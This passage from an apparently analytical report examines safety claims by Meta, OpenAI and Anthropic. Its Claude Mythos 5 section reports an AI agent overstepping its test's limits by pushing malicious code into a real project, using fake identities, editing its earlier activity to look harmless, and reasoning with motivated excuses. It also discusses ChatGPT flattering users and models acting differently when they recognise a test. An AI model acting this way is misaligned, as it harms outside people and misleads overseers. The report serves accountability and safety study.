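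The survey also tested whether Instagram's recent work had helped users. Instagram had withheld the changes its community teams made in the first half of 2021 from a "holdout" group of users, and it compared that group's answers with everyone else's on the issues the teams were working on. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People with the changes reported seeing less disturbing violence and having less trouble posting, but they had more concerns about privacy. The other issues compared showed no statistically significant difference. Half a year may be too short for some changes to take effect, and the survey could have missed small improvements. Still, a test like this could show whether safety work helps users, and Meta's public reports included nothing like it.

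### Meta's objections to the survey

After Béjar went public in 2023, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the survey had covered Instagram users worldwide and had not precisely defined an unwanted advance. Both points are true. The question was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", and one person may count a clumsy compliment that another would ignore. American parents also can't learn the rate in their own country from a worldwide figure.

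But a stricter definition would not necessarily be better, since the survey's purpose was to learn what users found unwelcome. The designers had also tried to avoid exaggeration by borrowing the answer "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" from TRIPS, an older company survey that had included it so that people would not report old incidents as recent ones.

The rates by age are also uncertain because only 67.5% of respondents got as far as giving their age. People who reported a problem had to answer extra questions before reaching the age question, which gave them more chances to drop out, so the rates may be too low.

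According to *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Béjar said that managers who had built careers on improving prevalence did not welcome the suggestion that this approach wasn't working. Stone called it "absurd" to suggest a conflict between the surveys and prevalence, and said Meta acted on both. Other internal documents show that the company valued surveys. TRIPS was already measuring users' perceptions across several apps, and Meta acknowledged internally that these could differ from its own classifications of harm. Meta therefore knew that prevalence was incomplete, but it led its public reports with prevalence and did not publish the survey results.

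### From 0.05% of views to 65% of users

Stone was right that the two sets of figures can be consistent, because prevalence is measured per view, the survey results are per person, and each person sees many posts.

The formula behind the rule of three converts prevalence into the chance that a user sees a violation. Suppose a user views 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the chance of seeing no violation in a week is 0.9995^2,100, or about 35%. So even at that low prevalence, about two in three such users could see at least one violating post in a given week.

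The 0.05% covers only bullying. Adding the lowest published estimates for nudity, hate speech, incitement and graphic violence on Instagram in late 2021 brings the total to 0.11% and the weekly chance to 90%.

The same formula shows why a large fall in prevalence may be less noticeable to users. Davis and Bhattacharyya reported that hate speech on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.03%. This reduction of about 70% is a real achievement if Meta's rules and labelling stayed comparable. But for someone with 2,100 views a week, the chance of seeing any hate speech that week would have fallen only from 89% to 47%.

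These calculations assume that violations are spread evenly among users. Some people see far more than others, so the share who see at least one is probably below 65%. In an extreme case, a tenth of users might each see about ten bullying posts per week while everyone else sees none. The prevalence would still be 0.05%, so the same figure could reflect a small annoyance for many people or a serious problem for a few.

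Prevalence also leaves out content that Meta's rules allow, so it could be zero even if users received many upsetting comments. Béjar's email described how someone had commented "Get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her, but Béjar said it was far from breaking any rule.

Nobody knew how much of the harm fell outside the rules. In an email, Béjar asked Zuckerberg, hypothetically, what would follow if enforcing policy could address only "a single digit percentage" of the harm. The email also said that 1% of the people who had a bad experience reported it, and that Meta removed the content in 2% of those cases. Out of 10,000 people with a bad experience, 100 would report it and two would see the content removed. That ratio makes Meta look worse than it should, because many of the issues in the survey, such as too many ads, didn't involve content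 Meta could remove.

Meta's prevalence figures were therefore justified in a narrow sense. Meta said what it had counted, disclosed that the figures left out bullying that can only be recognised with context, and had an outside check on the calculation for late 2021. But the claim that prevalence shows how well Meta is reducing bullying went too far, because the figure could fall while bullying that only its target can recognise became more common.

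### The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts

In 2026, courts examined Meta's wider statements about safety. On 24 March, a jury found the company liable for endangering children and misleading users about the safety of its platforms (Leib, 2026, *Meta hit with $375 million verdict in New Mexico child safety case*). According to the Associated Press, the jury concluded that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. The state had sued under a 1970 consumer protection law, and the penalty was $375 million.

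On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the second part of the case, which treated the harm to young people as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community. He found that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services, and to make its apps less addictive, verify ages better and do more to prevent sexual exploitation.

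Meta denied misleading anyone and said it had been "transparent about the challenges of identifying and removing bad actors and harmful content". Its enforcement reports partly support this defence, since Meta acknowledges in them that it misses some violations. But parents could not learn from that acknowledgement what the company's own surveys found about teenagers. Meta said it would appeal, and it can ask to postpone payment of the $942 million total until a higher court has ruled.

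In Los Angeles, another jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable in 2026 for harm to a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. Her case was about addictive design, so the verdict provides little evidence about Meta's moderation or its prevalence figures.

### The states' settlement

The largest case, which twenty-nine states brought against Meta in federal court in 2023, ended without a verdict. Four of the states went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026) set out their allegations that Meta had designed its apps to be addictive to children and had lied about the danger.

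Béjar testified that Meta's internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged in public. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudges teenagers to close the app. Ruwitch (2026) reported in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* that the states accused Mosseri of promoting the feature publicly when few teenagers used it.

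On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not with New Mexico. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, so the states' allegations remain unproven.

The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that about $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta will owe the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar restrictions and payments. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections, arguing that the protections would be fully effective only if its rivals adopted them too.

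Most of the required changes concern design. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them like counts. Teenagers will be able to choose a feed without personalised recommendations, but the recommender can remain the default. *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (Kopp, 2026), from the campaign group the Center for Digital Democracy, objects that the deal leaves the underlying business of selling young people's attention untouched. Meta must also respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, which is easy to check but does not ensure that the responses are right.

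The settlement also prohibits Meta from making further false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies with the terms, much as European law already requires audits of the largest platforms. The auditor will have access to staff, systems and raw data, so its examination could go much deeper than EY's. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding.

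Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that someone independent of Meta must measure how much harm young people experience, because the level "cannot be what Meta says it is". Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the outside check on Meta's statements but noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents will not be able to check what Meta tells them against the auditor's findings.

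## ChatGPT: an update that flattered users and safeguards that weakened in long conversations

In April 2025 OpenAI used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Four months later it acknowledged a separate fault, that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis could weaken as a conversation went on.

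### What OpenAI had said

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant's job is to help people, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". If users ask for criticism, the model should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a reply breaks this rule by praising a user's haiku without mentioning that it ignores the usual pattern of five, seven and five syllables.

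A specification describes how a company intends its product to behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI also made a claim about how its product actually behaved. The company had begun collecting difficult prompts to test each principle, and the first results showed "significant improvements" since the previous May, with "significant room for growth". This was a modest assurance with some evidence behind it, and it suggests that OpenAI had at least the beginnings of a test for flattery two months before the update.

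OpenAI had earlier given a much broader assurance in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), writing that "we thoroughly evaluate new models for potential risks" before release. More than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had tried to provoke bad behaviour from GPT-4o. The published list of topics they covered included self-harm but not flattery. They finished in June 2024, so their work did not cover an update trained the following spring.

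OpenAI also described each update briefly for users in its *Model Release Notes*. It said the update of 25 April 2025 made "subtle changes" to GPT-4o's replies and made it "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

### How training on approval produces flattery

A week after the release, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the company trains such updates. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights determine what the model learns.

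The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers.

In an invented example of how this can happen, a user asks about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.80 on the main quality signal and has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.70 and has an 80% chance. The total reward is a weighted average of the quality score and the chance of a thumbs-up.

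| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.770 | 0.715 |
| 30% | 0.740 | 0.730 |
| 45% | 0.710 | 0.745 |

Once the weight exceeds a third, flattery gets the higher reward, and training pushes the model toward it across millions of answers, even if nobody wants a flattering model.

The example also suggests why the fault was hard to foresee. OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In the table, adding 15 points to the weight looks harmless the first two times, but the third addition changes the outcome.

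### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a release. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. Expert testers talked to the model to see whether it behaved as it should. A small number of real users tried it in an A/B test, which gives different groups different versions and compares the results.

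The offline results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related issues, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

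The A/B test was realistic in that real people asked their own questions, but it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. A model that has learned to get approval will do well on a test of approval, so the test could not independently check the new training signal. A larger test would have given a more precise measure of how much users liked being flattered, but it would have had the same flaw.

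OpenAI weighed the good figures against the testers' unease and launched the update. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote. The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

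The release note's claim about "productive outcomes" went beyond this evidence, because neither the offline tests nor the trial had measured what happened to users after a conversation. The update also seems inconsistent with the promise of thorough evaluation, since OpenAI said its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of recognised safety risks. OpenAI's two accounts are unusually frank, though, and most of what outsiders know about the failure comes from them.

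OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to list known limitations when announcing updates. OpenAI said it withdrew an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week in June 2025 because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. Monitoring after release can catch faults that tests miss, but only after people have been exposed to them.

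### The admission about long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) described what ChatGPT should do when someone is in danger. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. If someone expressed suicidal intent, the model should point them to a crisis line. Separate software, called a classifier, was meant to block any answer that broke the safety rules.

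OpenAI then acknowledged that these safeguards worked better in "common, short exchanges" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer it should have refused. The classifier had also let some answers through because it rated them as less serious than they were.

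Long conversations would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model handles 99% of dangerous messages properly, and its mistakes are independent. Someone who sends 200 such messages has an 87% chance of receiving at least one bad answer, yet the model would score 99% on a test of single messages. If the safeguards also weaken during the conversation, the risk is higher, because the later answers are worse than the ones in the test.

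People who talk to ChatGPT for hours about their distress are the most exposed when safeguards weaken in long conversations. A company that tests mostly short exchanges can report a high safety score that is accurate for most users but overstates the protection for those who need it most.

In the following weeks OpenAI changed both the model and the product. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which applied safety rules more consistently in OpenAI's tests. Parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' and receive an alert if the software detected acute distress. On 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant, the everyday version of the model that had replaced GPT-4o as the default.

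### The October 2025 figures

Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of crisis and how well the company's models responded. The scores below come from automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The last column comes from clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o.

| Area | Weekly users showing signs | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
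|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Even with the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, 0.07% would be 350,000 people and 0.15% would be 750,000. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates could change materially. Because such conversations are rare, software that finds most of them will also flag many harmless ones, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false. The figures describe what people wrote to ChatGPT and don't show that ChatGPT caused their distress.

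OpenAI estimated that answers in live traffic that fell short of its standard had become 65% less common in the first two areas and about 80% less common in the third.

### Who set the standard and graded the answers

OpenAI wrote the standard itself, in detailed guides that describe good and bad answers, and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. Language models graded the automated tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The human graders were psychiatrists and psychologists from a network of nearly 300 clinicians that OpenAI had assembled. More than 170 network members helped with the project, some by rating answers and some by writing ideal answers for the models to give.

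An automated score of 92% means that OpenAI's software classified 92% of the answers as meeting the company's guides. It can't mean that any given psychiatrist would approve of 92% of the answers, because the clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

The choice of conversations also exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. If both are tested only on conversations in which the old model failed, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%, even though they are equally good. The effect would be smaller in practice because real models share many weaknesses. OpenAI did warn that the error rates were not typical of normal use.

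The clinicians' results suggest a smaller gain. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell by about 90% between August and October. The clinicians found only 39% fewer undesired answers than with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says handled such emergencies worse than the August version of GPT-5. The two tests used different conversations, so the results don't contradict each other. The clinicians' figure is still the safer guide because it doesn't depend on one language model grading another.

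On 26 August OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. This may well have been true, but readers could not tell from it how often GPT-5 still gave poor answers. When OpenAI later ran its new test on the August version of GPT-5, the model met the standard in 27% of the hard cases.

### Tests of long conversations

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in long conversations, based on a new set of hard cases drawn from real situations. Of all the published tests, this one came closest to the conditions in which the safeguards had failed. But OpenAI didn't specify in the text of the announcement whether the 95% refers to answers or to whole conversations. If 5% of answers fail independently, someone who receives 50 answers to messages as hard as those in the test has about a 92%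 chance of getting at least one bad answer.

A later result shows how much the 95% figure depended on the cases chosen. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described new training for conversations in which the danger becomes clear only gradually. In long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, "safe-response performance improved by 50%". OpenAI gave no starting level, but unless it meant that failures had halved, its models had been giving the intended answer in at most two-thirds of these cases before the change, since a higher rate could not rise by half. For conversations about harming others, the improvement was 16%.

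The same update dealt with warning signs spread over separate chats. A second model now writes short notes about serious risks, and ChatGPT can consult the notes in later conversations for a limited time. OpenAI reported that with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI's graders gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes.

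All of these are OpenAI's own results. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an independent watchdog group, found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had introduced in August, do not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The group urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version. The finding doesn't establish how often the protections fail, or whether they fail more often in longer conversations.

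### What a realistic test would need

OpenAI's best evidence about real use is its measurement of live traffic. This supports the claim that poor answers became less common after October 2025, provided that the company's software finds them about equally well before and after an update. The scores from the hard cases support only the narrower claim that the new model handled those cases better. A parent can't use them to estimate how likely ChatGPT is to respond badly to a child.

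OpenAI would have had a good chance of noticing the fault in April 2025 if it had replayed real past conversations, as Williams and colleagues there later did, and counted the flattering replies. This method is weaker for long conversations because the earlier replies come from an older model, so it doesn't show where a user and the new model would lead each other over several hundred messages. A tester must instead run whole conversations with the new model, using volunteers or software that plays the user, and grade the last answers as carefully as the first. Outside assessors working inside AI companies could run these tests without relying on the developer's choice of cases.

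The old figures don't describe the current version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and it has replaced the default model several times since.

### The lawsuits

OpenAI made the August 2025 admission while the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, were suing the company over his death. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* reported that they allege ChatGPT assisted in his suicide. OpenAI's statement was about long conversations in general and does not establish what happened in Raine's conversations.

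In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions, and coaches people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

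The eight complaints should not be counted as independent investigations, because the states share the same lawyers and large passages of the complaints are identical (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Fortune adds that all the incidents may predate ChatGPT for Teens, although the states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that "no system can be perfect", and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The allegation about testing bears most directly on the company's assurances, and OpenAI's own account of April 2025 partly supports it. But that account concerns one update and one missing test, and a court would have to decide whether OpenAI's public statements were deceptive.

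Other suits concern violence. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the company could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI made a similar argument in December 2026 in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died. The victims and their families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Those totals show that the safeguards often worked, but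 like Meta's proactive rate, they do not include the failures.

Days earlier, a federal judge had refused to keep all of the attacker's chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. The ruling does not address whether OpenAI is liable, but it should let outsiders count the answers that the company's totals omit and check whether refusals became less frequent as the conversations went on.

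## Claude Mythos 5: a developer's alignment assessment and a government test

ChatGPT affects people mainly through what it tells them, but an AI agent can also run programs and use websites, sometimes for hours, without anyone approving each step. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the open internet. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it.

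A model is aligned if it reliably acts as its developer intends and respects the limits people set for it. Anthropic tests its models for alignment before release.

### What Anthropic had published

Semafor pointed out that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" under its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Like OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution describes only intended behaviour.

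Anthropic hedged more when describing how its models actually behaved. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it wrote that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date", but that it sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. Anthropic rated the risk of significant harm from such actions "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Both statements were about Mythos Preview, so a buyer could not treat either as a promise about Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026.

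Anthropic already had some evidence of the weaknesses that mattered in July. A system card is an AI developer's report on a model's tests and known risks at release. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), evaluations in the Mythos 5 system card showed that language models don't always include all their thinking in their written reasoning. Earlier system cards had also described milder forms of the later misconduct. In one business test, Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, found reasons to take part in price-fixing after calling it unethical.

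The same assessment covers four other incidents, one involving Mythos 5, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real, so any assurance that Mythos 5 would stay within the limits of such an exercise would have lacked direct test evidence.

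### The July 2026 test

UK AISI wanted to measure the most that current models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, it therefore gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous behaviour. Each agent had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models.

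In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine Mythos 5 cases may not be independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a public software project, proposed a malicious change to the code and used invented identities to argue for it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

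AISI accepted part of the responsibility. Errors in some of its instructions made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had thus relied on alignment training to prevent such behavior, and the test showed that this assumption was wrong.

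Anthropic's first response focused more on the testing than on the model. It said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October, Anthropic was calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

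### Telling the model that the target was real

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had simply mistaken them for characters, better information should have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays in which AISI researchers tested this.

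An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue, while another program simulated realistic results for its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. They ran this 25 times for each of nine amounts of added information. Separately, they asked the model directly at the same point about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

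With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in each of the 25 runs. By the rule of three, the chance that it would stop was probably below 12%. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so some of these runs may have ended before the model did anything to the maintainer.

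An explicit order had much more effect than the facts. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Users normally give such orders in their own instructions rather than in a summary, and an order given that way might work even better.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. It cited the maintainer's public use of AI coding tools, which is common among real programmers, and dates in 2026, which was the correct year. It also argued, circularly, that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never depend on attacking a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that let the model continue, and call this pattern "motivated reasoning". Lack of ability probably doesn't explain it, since less capable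 Claude models made fewer such arguments. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they did not have the training data to check.

Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear for just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

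A model can therefore give good answers when a developer assesses it by asking what would be right to do, yet still behave badly in a long task. Reading the model's reasoning during the task provides better evidence, but Anthropic had already found that this can mislead too.

### What Anthropic corrected

On 30 July, before AISI made its incident public, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its own incidents. In each, Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation.

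Six weeks later, after running its own replays, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. In the replays, clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 admit more possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outsider would see its answers. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased and reckless, and that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

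The July explanation was unwarranted, even with the word "appeared", because it went beyond evidence that Anthropic's own system card had shown to be incomplete. But Anthropic corrected it in detail and published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the new account.

Anthropic also weakened a broader assurance. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering Mythos 5, it still argued that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. A failed attack on one software project doesn't refute a claim about catastrophes, but a maintainer can't infer from a low risk of catastrophe whether an agent will lie to them.

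On 23 October 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* alongside AISI's investigation. The company accepted that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope in nine runs and had affected real people and organisations.

### Better results from newer models

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and counted how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not go through with an attack, the last column gives the main reason found in its written reasoning.

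| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
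| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often if the task were easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs hit a length limit before they were due to end.

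The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but the size of the improvement depends on the test. When Anthropic recreated its own Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The rate fell by less than two-thirds, compared with at least 98% in AISI's exercises. Anthropic was unsure how far its figures applied outside the simulation, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

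### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can distort the results in either direction. If it works out that the testers are checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger. If it works out that its surroundings are simulated, it may attack more freely because nothing real is at stake, and the test would exaggerate the danger. This second possibility complicates the result for GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

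Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the cases it takes to be ordinary work, and never when it recognises an alignment test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will attack in 2% of all tests. An earlier version that behaved the same way in ordinary work but never recognised a test would have attacked in 20% of tests. The developer could then report a tenfold improvement even though nothing had changed for users.

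Only 2% of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 included reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The rate was much higher for the newer Claude models, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models behaved better because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point. In September, Anthropic had attributed its models' falling rates of biased reasoning to changes in training. It had some evidence for this, since adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

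In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings suggested that the model's treating the situation as a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

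### Whether the conditions were too unusual to matter

OpenAI's tests had missed faults that appeared in ordinary use of ChatGPT. In Anthropic's case, a test exposed misconduct that the company considers "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic adds that the cyber classifiers in Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. AISI agrees that its test conditions did not match public use, and it had no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing.

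For most users this is a good reply. An office worker can't use either the 21% from the original exercise or the 60% from the simulated ones to estimate how often Fable 5 will misbehave. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only hacking challenges.

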